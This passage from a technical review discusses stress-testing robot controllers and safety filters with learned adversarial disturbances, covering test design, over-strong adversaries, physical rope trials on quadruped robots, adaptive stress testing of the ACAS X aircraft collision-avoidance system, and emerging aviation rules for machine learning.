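Its reward was also better suited to testing accuracy than safety. For each of the three position coordinates, the controller receives 0.5 × e^(−0.37e) per step, where e is the error in metres. Increasing the error from zero to five metres lowers this reward by 0.42, but increasing it beyond ten metres lowers it by only about another 0.01. The adversary therefore had little to gain from turning a ten-metre deviation into a crash, unless the crash also ended the run.

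Testing a safety filter against the adversary it relies on can also make the test easy, as happened with the Q-CBF. *Winning a Won Game* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for a four-legged robot that has to jump across a 25-centimetre gap, land safely and stay upright. In simulation, a learned disturbance policy pushed the torso with up to 30 newtons, and the robot stayed safe in 86.9% of 1,000 episodes. The filter uses the same kind of policy to check actions. The paper does not report training a new adversary against the finished filter, so the worst-case safe rate could be much lower.

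The 1,000 episodes give a 95% confidence interval of 84.7 to 88.9% for the safe rate, but this covers only chance variation between episodes against one particular adversary. The same calculation for the critic filter in the gameplay study gives an interval of about 41 to 47% against its own adversary, yet another adversary reduced the safe rate to 10%.

Sometimes an attack is weak because of a programming error. Andam and colleagues found one in the published code for SA-Reg. This method trains a controller by searching for the alteration of each observation that most changes the controller's behaviour. The search starts from the unaltered observation, where the slope is exactly zero, so it needs random noise to move away from that point. The faulty code made this noise tiny early in training, and the error was copied into most later programs in the field.

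In that case the search was part of training, but a similar error in a test would make every controller look robust. A tester can check for such an error by first attacking a controller with a known weakness. That controller should do well under random disturbances, because otherwise even a faulty search could make it fail. The walking policy in the gameplay study would be a poor choice, since random pushes already made it fail in 97% of games.

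### Finding stronger attacks

Vinitsky and colleagues used a population of adversaries for training, and a population is also useful for testing. The simplest approach is to train several new adversaries and report the lowest safe rate. But different adversaries may cause failures from different starting states, so it is better to count a starting state as safe only if the controller survives every adversary from that state.

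The difference can be large. In the gameplay study, the fallback controller's lowest safe rate was 17%. If the other three adversaries caused no failures from the states it survived in that test, its combined safe rate is also 17%. If the four adversaries' failures were statistically independent, it would be

0.37 × 0.38 × 0.17 × 0.44 ≈ 0.01

or about 1%. Nguyen and colleagues used the same 1,000 starting states for every pairing, so their records would be enough to calculate the true figure, but the paper gives only the separate rates.

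Their table also shows the value of cross-play, which tests every controller against every adversary, including those trained against other controllers. When several adversaries already exist, cross-play requires only extra simulated games. It revealed that the safe rates of the fallback controller and the critic filter were overstated, which testing each scheme against only its own adversary would have missed.

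It is also possible to say roughly what another training run would add. Suppose a tester draws the settings and seed at random for each adversary. Before any of them trains, each of n + 1 adversaries is equally likely to turn out the strongest. The chance that the next one will beat the n already tried is therefore

1/(n + 1)

ignoring ties. This is one in two after a single adversary, one in 20 after 19, and one in 100 after 99. By this measure, a study that trains one adversary per controller has barely started its search.

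However, the calculation applies only to adversaries from the same training procedure, and it doesn't estimate how much stronger the next one might be. For example, the 600 SA-RL attackers that left the walker at 4,701 missed a much stronger attack. Some of the effort should therefore go into training adversaries with different algorithms, starting weights and rewards.

Starting weights matter especially when the tester continues training an existing adversary. This is faster than starting from scratch, and the result should be at least as strong if training goes well. But the adversary may stay stuck on the attack it learned during co-training, which the controller has already learned to resist. Training some adversaries from random weights avoids this problem.

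The adversary's reward may also need to change after co-training. In RACER, the adversary's reward during training is

−(r + R(x))

where r is the controller's reward and R(x) measures how much danger the robot is already in, for example because its torso is too low. The adversary loses reward when the danger is high, so it learns to ease off and gives the robot a chance to recover. Wu and colleagues found that this made training on a walking robot more stable. In a safety test, the same reward would discourage the adversary from finishing off a robot that was about to fall. Their final attacker had the explicit aim of degrading the controller's performance, which is closer to what a test needs.

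Another option is to train one disturbance policy to respond to many controllers, as Oh and colleagues did for the Q-CBF. In the jumping study, they started from a policy that had mostly learned to respond to one fallback controller. They froze the critic and trained a copy of this policy, on states and actions from varied controllers, to find the push that the critic rates as most harmful in each case.

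Such a policy can attack a new controller immediately, which makes it a quick first test. However, it inherits the critic's errors. The critic also estimates what will happen if the fallback controller takes over at the next tick, but the filtered robot may keep trying to jump. A new adversary that learns from the filtered robot's actual falls has neither problem, so it remains the better final test.

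### What a test report should state

A safe rate from any of these tests is an upper limit on the worst-case safe rate for the starting states in question, apart from sampling error. A report should say so, and give readers enough detail to judge how hard the tester tried to lower it:

- It should define D, including any limits on how fast the disturbance can change, and explain where the limits came from. It should also say what the adversary could observe.
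- The adversary's reward, the length of each run and the choice of starting states belong in the report, because an adversary that learns to reduce average performance may never look for a crash.
- Readers need the number of adversaries of each kind, the range of settings, the random seeds and the amount of training. Unsuccessful attackers count too, since they show how rare the successful ones were.
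- The report should give the safe rate against every adversary, including the co-trained one and any that were trained on other controllers, and the share of starting states from which the controller survived them all. An average is not a substitute.
- A graph of the lowest safe rate against the number of adversaries tried would show whether the rate was still falling when the search stopped.
- Results for random disturbances and for a controller with a known weakness help to establish that the attack works.
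- If the developers changed the controller after seeing the results, or chose it from several candidates because it did well, they should say so and attack the final version with new adversaries.
- The most damaging disturbance sequences should be available for others to replay.

Andam and colleagues report their ranges of settings, software and computing time, so others can repeat or extend the search. Nguyen and colleagues report the result of every pairing, but not how long they trained each adversary or how many they tried.

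## Studies of adversaries that are stronger than reality

A learned adversary can show that a controller fails in the simulated model under the declared disturbance set, but the same controller may not fail in the real world. For example, the trolley that failed under pushes of 0.3 is safe on a track where no push exceeds 0.2. An adversary that is too strong can lead a tester to reject a sound controller. When used in training or inside a safety filter, it can make a machine too cautious to do its job.

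Some unrealistic failures are easy to recognise. *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies* (2020) mentions earlier tests in which an adversarial car approached the car under test from behind at high speed, which made a collision extremely hard to avoid. The value of the safety game was probably negative, so even the best controller would have crashed, and the crash reveals little about the controller under test. Unrealistic failures are harder to recognise when each disturbance looks reasonable by itself and only the combination is unrealistic.

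### Disturbances that change too freely

The Isaacs equation lets the adversary pick any value in D at every tick, whatever it picked before. Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*, give the example of a pendulum whose mass and rod length are uncertain. A real rod may stretch or wear slowly, but the equation allows a short, heavy pendulum at one tick and a long, light one at the next. A controller that guards against such jumps becomes very conservative. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, also note that real uncertainty is usually linked across time, while earlier robust methods typically studied disturbances independent from one moment to the next.

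This freedom, called rectangularity, means that the worst case in one state does not restrict the worst case in another, which makes the mathematics tractable. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) show in *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* that two forms of rectangularity are the only models of uncertainty that work with dynamic programming, the method behind exact solutions. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) notes that the sets that make the best use of limited data are often not rectangular, and that solving problems with non-rectangular sets can be NP-hard. Rectangularity also affects the evaluation of a finished controller. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) computed the worst case for one fixed policy in two ways, and the estimate was less pessimistic when the uncertainty was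 linked across states.

Zouitine and colleagues limit how fast the uncertain parameters, ψ, can change:

‖ψ(t+1) − ψ(t)‖ ≤ L

They treat ψ as part of the state, so the adversary chooses only the next small change to ψ, and dynamic programming works again. This adds a state variable for every parameter, and a grid limited to about six variables rarely has room for them.

They tested the idea on five simulated robots, each with three uncertain parameters scaled to run from 0 to 1. With L = 0.001, a parameter needed at least 1,000 steps to cross its range. To test each finished controller, they trained a new adversary under this limit for five million steps. Their scale gives 0 to a conventional controller and 1 to a controller from M2TD3, an established robust method whose adversary can change the parameters freely. Adding the limit to M2TD3's training, so that controllers no longer trained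 against changes faster than the test allowed, raised its average score to 2.9. Training with random parameters scored 1.47, and the original robust adversarial method of Pinto and colleagues scored −0.08, about the same as no robust training.

Zouitine and colleagues cite the convergence of training as evidence that these newly trained adversaries were strong enough, but convergence does not rule out a more harmful attack.

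An adversary's information can be as unrealistic as its actions. The adversary in this study observes the controller's action before choosing the next parameters, whereas real wind doesn't respond to the controller at all. Observing the action adds little against a frozen, deterministic controller, because the adversary can learn to predict the action from the state. Observing the state is a bigger advantage because it lets a learned adversary time a tug for the instant when a robot's leg leaves the ground, while a natural disturbance would occur at that instant only by coincidence.

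Such coincidences can happen often enough to matter. Suppose that random tugs come from eight directions, ten times a second, and that a fall takes ten particular tugs in a row. The chance that any ten consecutive tugs match that sequence is one in 8¹⁰, or about one in a billion. A single robot under constant tugging would encounter the sequence about once in 3.4 years, but a fleet of a thousand would encounter it about every 30 hours. These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the tugs are independent. If real gusts tend to persist, ten tugs from the same side are far more common than the figures suggest, and a rapid zigzag is far rarer.

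### One maximum for every place

A disturbance can also be realistic in one place and unrealistic elsewhere. *From Space to Time* simulated a drone in a city where the wind was strongest near the bottom of the gaps between buildings. A safety filter that assumed the strongest wind everywhere had no failures in 50 flights, but the drone often never left the region where it started. On average, it got no closer to its goals than 1.95 units, in a flight area 8 units wide and 2.5 high. With a filter that assumed the wind would stay at its current strength, the drone descended into stronger wind, and 96% of the flights failed.

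The proposed solution, disturbance recasting, treats variation in space as variation in time, because a drone flying into a windier area experiences a rising wind. If the wind changes by at most L_d per unit of distance and the drone's state changes by at most M per second, the wind cannot grow faster than L_d × M per second. The researchers therefore computed safety values for winds that grow at a steady rate until they reach the maximum, d_max. In flight, the filter estimates the current wind, w, and its rate of growth, r, and calculates

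T = (d_max − w) / r

T is the time left before the wind would reach its maximum. If the maximum is 0.75 and a wind of 0.25 is growing by 0.25 per second, T is two seconds. The filter uses the safety value for that time to check whether the drone can still get back to a refuge above the buildings, where it can withstand even the strongest wind.

With values computed on a grid, 2% of flights failed and the average distance to the goals fell to 0.78. With learned values, 34% failed and the distance was 1.02. The paper attributes the difference largely to errors in the learned values, since many of the failures happened outside the windy areas. In a trial with small real drones, the learned version completed all five flights, while the filter that assumed constant wind completed one of five. The researchers simulated the wind in this trial by altering the drone's measured velocity as if a gust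 had pushed it.

The method needs reliable estimates of the wind and its growth. If the wind starts to rise faster than in the recent measurements, T is too long and the drone may turn back too late. Always assuming the fastest possible growth would remove this risk, but the paper describes that version as very conservative too.

### Failures that belong to the simulator

A disturbance policy earns as much reward for a realistic fall as for one caused by a faulty model of the ground, so training may steer the policy towards errors in the simulator.

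Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, measured how often failures found by a search depend on the simulator. They tested three lane-keeping systems by evolving road shapes that made the car leave its lane, and counted a failure as valid only if it occurred in all three of their driving simulators. On one 70-metre road with three curves, for example, a system left its lane in two simulators but not in the third. When the search used a single simulator, 47% of the failures it found were valid. Searching on two simulators at once raised the share to 70%.

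This search evolved roads rather than training a disturbance policy, so the percentages may not carry over. But a learned adversary also optimises for failure inside one simulator, usually with far more freedom than a choice of road shape. Disagreement between simulators does not show which one is right, so a failure that appears in only one may be real, and discarding it automatically would risk overstating safety. Replaying a recorded failure can also be inconclusive. According to Sorokin and colleagues, the same test in the same simulator sometimes passes and sometimes fails, for instance because of timing problems between the simulator and the driving software.

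### Measuring the effort that a failure takes

Instead of fixing a maximum force, a tester can ask how much total disturbance it takes to make a controller fail. So, Yu and Fan (2026), in *LEAP-CBF*, call this quantity the least-effort adversarial potential. For a fixed fallback controller and a starting state x, it is

J(x) = the minimum of ∫ ℓ(d(t)) dt over all disturbances that lead to failure

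where ℓ(d) is the effort per second, such as |d| or d². J is zero in the failure set and infinite wherever no disturbance can cause a failure.

The trolley shows how this differs from distance. Here, the effort of a push is its size. At 0.8 to the right or left of the middle, the trolley is equally close to the end of the track. On the right, the motor can move it back by only 0.2 in the next step, so a push of just over 0.4 is enough to cause a failure. On the left, the motor can move it back by 0.4, so a failure takes a push of just over 0.6.

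From the middle, the attack with the smallest total force is a single push of just over 1. The eight pushes of 0.3 in the earlier attack add up to 2.4. A budget of 1 would rule out that attack but allow a single push of 0.9, three times the old limit. A budget permits some disturbances that a maximum force forbids, so it isn't simply a milder version of that limit.

If the total effort over a run stays below a budget B, the fallback controller cannot fail from any state where J(x) is at least B, because causing a failure takes at least J(x) of effort. The safety filter built by So and colleagues uses this fact. It runs the ordinary controller while J is above B and switches to the fallback when J drops to B. The total effort after the switch is also below B, so the fallback remains safe.

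To estimate J, they train an adversary to cause a failure with as little effort as possible, which discourages it from pushing at full force. They then train the fallback to avoid states where little effort is needed to cause a failure, freeze it, and train the adversary again.

In one simulation, a robot with a top speed of 0.6 metres per second had to travel 12 metres through five others that moved at 0.9, and an adversary could briefly push a nearby robot towards it. Filters based on ISAACS protected the robot too little when their disturbance bound was small and impeded its progress when the bound was large. The effort-based filter offered a better trade-off between collisions and completed trips than the ISAACS filters did at any bound tried. It also performed best when six simulated robots swapped places with motor delays that were absent from training, though an ISAACS filter was competitive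 at moderate delays.

The crowd test suited the method because its disturbances were brief and strong, which a budget handles well. A budget handles persistent disturbances poorly. For example, the trolley can withstand a constant push of 0.05 forever, but that push uses up a budget of 1 after 20 steps, and the guarantee no longer holds.

Learning J also brings back the adversary gap. Any attack the adversary finds takes at least as much effort as the easiest one, so an adversary that misses the easiest attack makes a state look more robust than it is. Where the adversary seems unable to cause a failure, the program assigns a large fixed value, which would be badly wrong if an attack existed. The guarantees, as So and colleagues state, apply to the exact J and do not automatically extend to the learned one.

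*Taming the Adversary* uses effort to restrain an adversary during training. Its adversary tries to maximise a ratio:

(discounted total cost) / (discounted total of squared force)

Here the cost measures how far the system strays from its target and how hard the controller works. Doubling the force quadruples the denominator, so it benefits the adversary only if the cost more than quadruples. In the logarithm of the ratio, the adversary's slope is

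∇J₁/J₁ − ∇J₂/J₂

where J₁ is the total cost and J₂ the total squared force. The controller still just minimises the cost.

The hardest test was balancing a two-link pendulum on a moving cart. Under a constant sideways force of 4, the pendulum fell in 8% of runs with the new controller and in 54 to 100% with the five main alternatives. One of these alternatives had trained against an ordinary learned adversary with the same force limit of 5. Under a force of 6, beyond that limit, the pendulum fell in 78% of runs with the new controller and in 87 to 100% with the others. On an easier single pendulum, the new controller ranked third of six under the largest force. The paper notes that a constant force is not a worst-case test, so these results compare training methods but do not measure the worst-case margin.

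The same ratio would make a poor objective for a final safety test. If a force of 1 leads to a cost of 10 and a force of 5 to a cost of 100, the ratios of cost to squared force are 10 and 4. The adversary would apply the weaker force even if only the stronger one made the pendulum fall.

### What caution costs in ordinary use

*Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2021) was an early warning about these drawbacks. Their wheeled robot followed a person, using one neural network to read the person's gestures from camera images and another to steer by laser scans. They trained versions of the steering network that provably never drove forward when the scan showed an obstacle within 20 centimetres in front. The conventional network completed all seven test scenarios, while the safer versions completed five, four and none as the definition of an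 obstacle became stricter.

The gesture network showed a similar pattern. It misread two gestures when trained against very small changes to the images, as many as the conventional network did, but 18 when trained against changes twice as large, which a person still could not see. Yet the conventional steering network was not safe either, because a contrived laser scan could make it drive towards a large object 10 centimetres away.

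In a follow-up, *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) tested 456 models with newer training methods. They concluded that the loss of ordinary accuracy still outweighed the gain in robustness by an order of magnitude. The tradeoff was more favourable in gesture recognition, where a conventional network recognised 93.5% of gestures in new images but only 2.3% in validation images under attack. The best adversarially trained network, which was much larger, scored 88.9% and 89.7% on the same two tests. In simulated driving, however, no network trained against the largest attacks could drive safely, while most conventional ones completed all 200 runs in familiar conditions.

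Both studies altered what the robot sensed, and their networks learned from labelled examples. Later work with physical disturbances suggests that the effect of adversarial training on ordinary performance depends on the adversary. In *Taming the Adversary*, with no disturbance, the controller trained with the ratio had about a thirtieth of the conventional controller's cost on the double pendulum but about three times its cost on the single pendulum. In the study by Zouitine and colleagues, limiting the rate of change raised M2TD3's average score with constant parameters from 1.0 to 2.9, so a more realistic adversary also led to better ordinary performance.

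### The case for hard bounds

Defenders of hard bounds reply that a more realistic D requires knowledge designers seldom have. To exclude a disturbance as too rare, designers would need to know how likely it is, and there are few records of rare events. *From Space to Time* itself describes detailed prior information about disturbances as "rarely available in real world settings". A limit on how fast the wind can change or how long a push can last is also an assumption, and if it is wrong, the test may exclude disturbances that cause failures in practice.

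Some of the results above support this view. In the simulated city, only the filter that assumed maximum wind everywhere had no failures. The adaptive filter failed on 2% of flights, which would be unacceptable for a drone over a real city.

Zouitine and colleagues also tested controllers on 1,000 combinations of constant parameters and took the worst result. Among controllers that could observe the parameters, M2TD3 scored 1.31 after training with the unrestricted adversary and 0.39 after training with the slow one. The slow adversary can also hold parameters constant, so the lower score suggests that training with it did not prepare the controller for some failures it could have caused. The evidence is weak because scores varied widely between training runs, and controllers that could not observe the parameters scored about 1.0 after training with either adversary.

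It makes sense to start a safety test with the wide D, because engineers can investigate false alarms before deployment, whereas a narrower D could leave real failures undiscovered. They can then repeat the search with a smaller force, a slower rate of change or a second simulator. Each restriction needs a newly trained adversary, because a weakened version of the old attack may not be the most damaging one under the new limits. If the failures disappear only under a restriction that no measurement supports, the controller has not yet passed.

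## Physical trials and the practice of certification

A trial on a real machine avoids the simulator's errors, but somebody has to supply the disturbances. When researchers tried the gameplay filter and MAGICS on four-legged robots, a person acted as the adversary by pulling a rope.

### Tugging at real robots

Nguyen and colleagues tested the gameplay filter on two commercial robots, the Spirit S40 from Ghost Robotics and the Go2 from Unitree. They trained it entirely in simulation. For the Go2, they kept the training settings from the S40, swapped in a model of the new robot and added inputs from its foot sensors.

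A person tugged at the robot's torso while it walked towards a goal. A force gauge took 1,000 readings a second and gave a warning at 40 newtons and another at 50, the limit in D. Each controller had ten runs on the S40. A run usually contained several tugs, so the researchers also counted each tug separately, treating pulls less than a second apart as one. If the robot fell, they attributed the fall to the latest tug and counted the earlier ones as withstood.

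Their count of tugs within the limit allows a 10% error, so it includes forces of up to 55 newtons. Subtracting that count from the total gives the number of tugs above 55 newtons.

| Controller on the S40 | Runs without a fall | Tugs up to 55 N withstood | Stronger tugs withstood | Terrain runs without a fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gameplay filter | 7 of 10 | 33 of 35 | 20 of 21 | 10 of 10 |
| Critic filter | 4 of 10 | 10 of 15 | 12 of 13 | 5 of 10 |
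| Walking policy, no filter | 0 of 10 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 11 | 5 of 10 |

Two of the gameplay filter's three falls came from tugs of up to 55 newtons. These tugs may have slightly exceeded the declared limit, since the lowest peak force in any of the filter's failed runs was 52.7 newtons. The other two controllers clearly failed within that limit, the critic filter in a run that peaked at 40 newtons and the unfiltered policy in one that peaked at 41.4.

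With the critic filter, the robot withstood almost all the stronger tugs but only two thirds of the weaker ones. This may be partly because a fall cuts a tug short. If the robot falls when a steadily increasing pull reaches 40 newtons, the trial counts as a fall under a weak tug. If it stays up until the force reaches 70, the same kind of pull counts as a strong tug that it withstood. The falls at low force are still real failures, but we can't tell from the table how the chance of a fall depends on the strength of the pull.

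The terrain trials did not use a rope. The robot crossed an area of two by four metres with a 15-degree slope along one edge and two foam mounds, 5 and 15 centimetres high. D covered only flat ground, so these runs tested the filter outside its declared conditions. All ten runs with the gameplay filter were safe, but with so few runs, a true failure rate of up to about 26% is plausible. The gameplay filter was slow, taking 41 seconds on average to reach the goal. In the runs they completed, the critic filter averaged 34 seconds and the unfiltered policy 16.

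For the Go2, Nguyen and colleagues counted whole runs rather than individual tugs. The gameplay filter kept the robot from falling in all five runs where the force stayed within 50 newtons and in three of the five where the force went higher. When the handmade walking policy that the filter was protecting ran on its own, the robot fell in all ten runs, although the force never exceeded 50 newtons and peaked at 15 in one of them.

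The Go2's built-in walking controller did almost as well as the filter, passing all five runs within the limit and two of the five beyond it. The filter survived a peak of 215 newtons, compared with 135 for the built-in controller, but a difference of one run in ten is no evidence that the filter is safer. The trials do suggest that the filter can make a very fragile walking policy roughly as sturdy as a commercial one. They provide weaker evidence about failures within D, because five runs without a fall are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 45%.

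In another test on the S40, the researchers looked for the strongest pull that each controller could withstand from four directions. The learned fallback controller withstood at least 100 newtons from every direction, and 150 from one. A controller trained with random disturbances instead of an adversary withstood between 43 and 72. Some of the recorded maxima are too low, because the robot moved with the rope and the person could not pull any harder in ten attempts. The results are still good physical evidence that training against an adversary helps, although a fixed crouching stance did better from every direction.

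Nguyen and colleagues caution against detailed comparisons of the physical results, since nobody can repeat a tug exactly. The MAGICS trials have the same problem. Wang and colleagues trained one Go2 controller with MAGICS and another with ISAACS, both against simulated tugs of up to 50 newtons, and used each in a filter that relied on that controller's critic. The MAGICS robot stayed up through 25 seconds of tugging that peaked above 120 newtons, while the ISAACS robot fell under a weaker pull.

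Wang and colleagues plot the forces but don't give the number of trials, so the difference may be due to the direction or timing of the pulls. A peak of 120 newtons is also less than the Go2's built-in controller withstood in the other study. Even a win in a fair comparison would not show that the MAGICS controller's adversary was a best response, and the method's local convergence theorem doesn't establish this either.

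### Why the filter can do well on the rope and badly in simulation

In simulation, the gameplay filter had a safe rate of only 3% against the adversary trained to defeat it, with the same limit of 50 newtons. In the physical trial, where a person pulled on a rope, it withstood 33 of 35 tugs of up to 55 newtons. Both results can be correct, because the person and the trained adversary applied force in very different ways.

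The simulated adversary receives the robot's full state every hundredth of a second and was trained against this filter, so it can time its pushes to the robot's steps. A person sees the robot and hears the gauge's warnings, but needs perhaps a fifth of a second to react, during which the adversary can make 20 choices. The person also didn't test thousands of sequences of tugs to find the most effective one.

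The adversary can also apply forces that a rope cannot, because a rope can only pull from where it is attached towards the person holding it. The adversary can push or press down on the torso. From one tick to the next, it can also reverse a full-strength force or move the point where the force acts by up to 20 centimetres.

The effect of each difference is hard to judge. Random disturbances in the simulator have the same freedom as the adversary, yet the filter kept the robot up in most of those games. This suggests that freedom alone does little harm without a search for a sequence of forces that topples the robot. But random forces that keep changing direction largely cancel out, so they may be gentler than a steady pull by hand. A better experiment would train a new adversary that can only pull from a fixed point and change its force no faster than a human arm can. If the safe rate stayed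 near 3%, the unrealistic forces would not be the cause of the low rate.

The robot may also fall more easily in simulation than in reality. The rope trials can't determine whether this is so, because a person cannot reproduce the simulated attack. A motor-driven cable might reproduce parts of it.

Whether the simulated falls should count against the filter depends on D, which here includes every force of up to 50 newtons on the torso, however fast it changes. Nguyen and colleagues argue that designers should take the declared set literally. They point out that engineers don't certify an elevator for 95% of the loads below its limit, or a bridge for 99% of earthquakes up to magnitude 8. By this standard the filter fails, because the adversary found forces within D that make the simulated robot fall.

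If designers consider some of these forces irrelevant, Nguyen and colleagues would have them change D. This reasonably answers the complaint that worst-case tests are too conservative, but the filter would then need a new stress test. The rope trials can't replace that test because they did not include a search for the worst case.

Nguyen and colleagues don't present the filter as ready for certification. They write that nobody should put it "in sole charge of a truly safety-critical system" until it has stronger theoretical backing.

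### A search for likely aircraft collisions

Aviation has already used an adversarial search in approving a safety system, though the search had a different goal. ACAS X warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them to climb, descend or level off, usually 20 to 40 seconds ahead. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed it to replace TCAS, which airliners have carried since the 1990s.

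Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) explain in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that ACAS X looks up its decisions in a table that engineers computed by dynamic programming. The method resembles the grid solution of a safety game, but it optimises the average outcome under a probabilistic model of aircraft motion rather than the outcome under the worst disturbance. The average includes a penalty for every alert, because pilots who receive too many unnecessary alerts may stop trusting the system.

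Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used a flight simulator to search for failures in prototypes of ACAS X. The disturbance was the pilots' behaviour, which the search could choose whenever they were not following an ACAS X instruction. A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

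If pilots can do anything, a determined adversary will almost always find a collision. Lee and colleagues compare this to an oncoming car that swerves into your lane at the last moment. They therefore searched for the most likely failure, using a reward of this form:

near collision: R = Σ log p(d(t)) + B

no near collision: R = Σ log p(d(t)) − m

Here p(d(t)) is the probability density of the pilots' actions at time t, B is a bonus for causing a near collision, and m is the smallest distance between the aircraft. The densities come from a statistical model of American air traffic, based on radar data. An unusual manoeuvre has a low density, which lowers the reward, so the search uses one only if it helps to cause a near collision. This keeps the adversary fairly realistic without a hard limit on its actions, but the result depends on the accuracy of the traffic model.

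The search method was Monte Carlo tree search, a form of reinforcement learning that builds a tree of possible sequences and spends more simulations on the promising branches. The search started over for each encounter, whereas a learned adversary like the one in ISAACS has to use one policy in every state. Because the FAA had supplied ACAS X as a compiled program whose internal state was hidden, Lee and colleagues had the search choose the random seeds that determined the pilots' actions.

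The search found near collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft, using 2,000 iterations for each encounter. With three aircraft, it found them in 25 of 100. These figures are not accident rates, because the aircraft started on courses likely to bring them close together and the search then steered them towards a collision. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, ordinary random simulation found no near collisions.

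Several failures arose from the five seconds that a simulated pilot takes to respond to the first instruction. In one, ACAS X told the higher aircraft to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude before the pilot reacted, so the pilot began to climb from below the other aircraft. Other failures required a fast turn combined with a steep descent, or a pilot who at first did the opposite of what ACAS X advised. Lee and colleagues considered these very rare in practice.

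In encounters between three aircraft, the search found a flaw in how they coordinate. Each pair of aircraft exchanges messages about which one should go up and which should go down. In rare cases, every aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two, and all three followed the same instruction, so they gained no vertical separation. The developers already knew about the flaw and were working on it. Finding it again suggests that the search worked, much as a successful attack on a controller with a known weakness would.

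Lee and colleagues say that when the search found no near collision, it is uncertain whether none was possible or the search missed one. The tree search should approach the best solution with unlimited simulations, but it ran for only 2,000 iterations.

Lee and colleagues also compared ACAS X with TCAS by running both in parallel and rewarding the search when ACAS X failed and TCAS did not. They searched from 2,700 starting situations and kept the ten best sequences from each. ACAS X alone failed in 28 sequences, from ten starting situations. When they reversed the roles, TCAS alone failed in 39 sequences, from 22 starting situations. They found this reassuring, but the numbers are small and depend on how easily the search can find each system's failures. Much stronger evidence came from about 75 million simulated encounters, in which ACAS X had 17% fewer near collisions than TCAS.

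### What the search contributed to approval

A near collision in the simulator did not disqualify ACAS X. Lee and colleagues note that the risk can't be eliminated, because sensors are noisy, pilots take time to respond and the system must not alert too often. In some of the failures, an aircraft flying level suddenly accelerated towards another as they were about to pass. ACAS X could guard against this by intervening earlier, but pilots would then receive more unnecessary alerts in ordinary traffic. The designers had to weigh the risk of collision against these extra alerts, so the likelihood of each failure mattered.

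Regulators judge collision avoidance systems partly by their risk ratio, the probability of a near collision with the system divided by the probability without it. A worst-case search cannot estimate that ratio and can only show how the remaining failures happen. Nguyen and colleagues want a different standard for robots, under which one failure within D is enough to refuse a certificate.

Lee and colleagues reported their findings to the ACAS X developers and wrote that the results "contributed to the certification case". In September 2018, the American standards organisation RTCA accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS, an early step in the approval process. Katz and colleagues describe how RTCA and its European counterpart agree on minimum performance standards, which aviation authorities then turn into requirements for manufacturers. A manufacturer must still show that its own equipment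 complies before an authority approves it for a particular type of aircraft.

The search was also only one part of the evidence. Katz and colleagues note that neither stress tests nor estimates of failure probability give guarantees, and researchers also applied several formal methods to collision avoidance. Developers estimated the risk with large random simulations, and spent 15 months alternating between such evaluations and changes to the system.

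Flight tests had a modest role. In two test campaigns, the developers of ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft, flew 279 scripted encounters. According to Katz and colleagues, such tests are meant to reveal practical problems and check whether the simulator is accurate, not to demonstrate that a system is safe enough. Ordinary airline pilots then flew with ACAS Xa for nine months, which led to further adjustments.

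The rope trials could serve the same purpose. Fifty-six tugs are far too few to establish a low failure rate, but the gauge recorded the force throughout every run. Researchers could apply the same forces to the simulated robot and check whether it staggers and falls as the real one did. They would also need to know the direction of each pull. Close agreement would make the simulated attacks more credible, while large differences would be a reason to correct the simulator before drawing conclusions from the 3% safe rate.

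Adaptive stress testing has since spread to other aviation software. Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, used it on the part of a commercial system, then under development, that predicts an aircraft's path. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs with Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes its use on a prototype of ACAS sXu, the version for small drones. According to that paper, the purpose of such validation is both to certify the final system and to guide changes during development.

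### Rules for machine learning in aviation

Engineers wrote the rules of TCAS by hand, and ACAS X already departed from that approach. Katz and colleagues expect that systems with neural networks will need new approval processes that consider the wider system around the network.

Europe has begun to write such rules. In March 2024, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, published the second issue of its guidance on machine learning, which covers AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that cooperates with them (Level 2). In 2025, the agency issued a formal proposal, the Notice of Proposed Amendment on AI trustworthiness, which responds to the requirements of the EU's AI Act.

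Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for the same two levels. It sets out a general framework, which the agency planned to apply to particular areas of aviation in a second proposal in 2026. A safety filter that overrides a controller without human input seems to go beyond both levels. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists advanced automation separately among the agency's work for 2024 to 2027.

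Waller also lists trustworthy AI tools as a separate topic. This distinction could matter for learned adversaries, which can be either a tool for testing the machine or part of the machine. Engineers can check a test adversary's results by other means before anyone relies on them. They can't do this for the adversary inside a running gameplay filter, so a regulator would have good reason to demand much stronger evidence for that adversary.

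## Proofs and statistical bounds that do not rely on the adversary being the worst

If a filter doesn't use a learned adversary while it runs, its check doesn't depend on how strong that adversary is. Hsu and colleagues built such a filter for their simulated race car. It keeps the learned controller from ISAACS but checks it against every disturbance in D, not just the one the adversary would pick.

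### A filter that checks every disturbance

At each tick, an ordinary driving policy proposes an action. As in the gameplay filter, a simulated car takes this action for one tick and then follows the learned controller for H more ticks, but here the simulation has no disturbance. This produces planned states, x̄(τ), and planned inputs, ū(τ), where τ counts the ticks.

A real disturbance will push the car off this plan, and nothing guarantees that the learned controller would bring it back. The filter therefore adds a tracking controller, which corrects in proportion to the deviation:

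u = ū(τ) + K(τ)(x − x̄(τ))

The matrix K comes from the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard method that weighs the size of the deviation against the effort of correcting it.

As long as the deviation δ is small, the dynamics are nearly linear, and each deviation determines the next:

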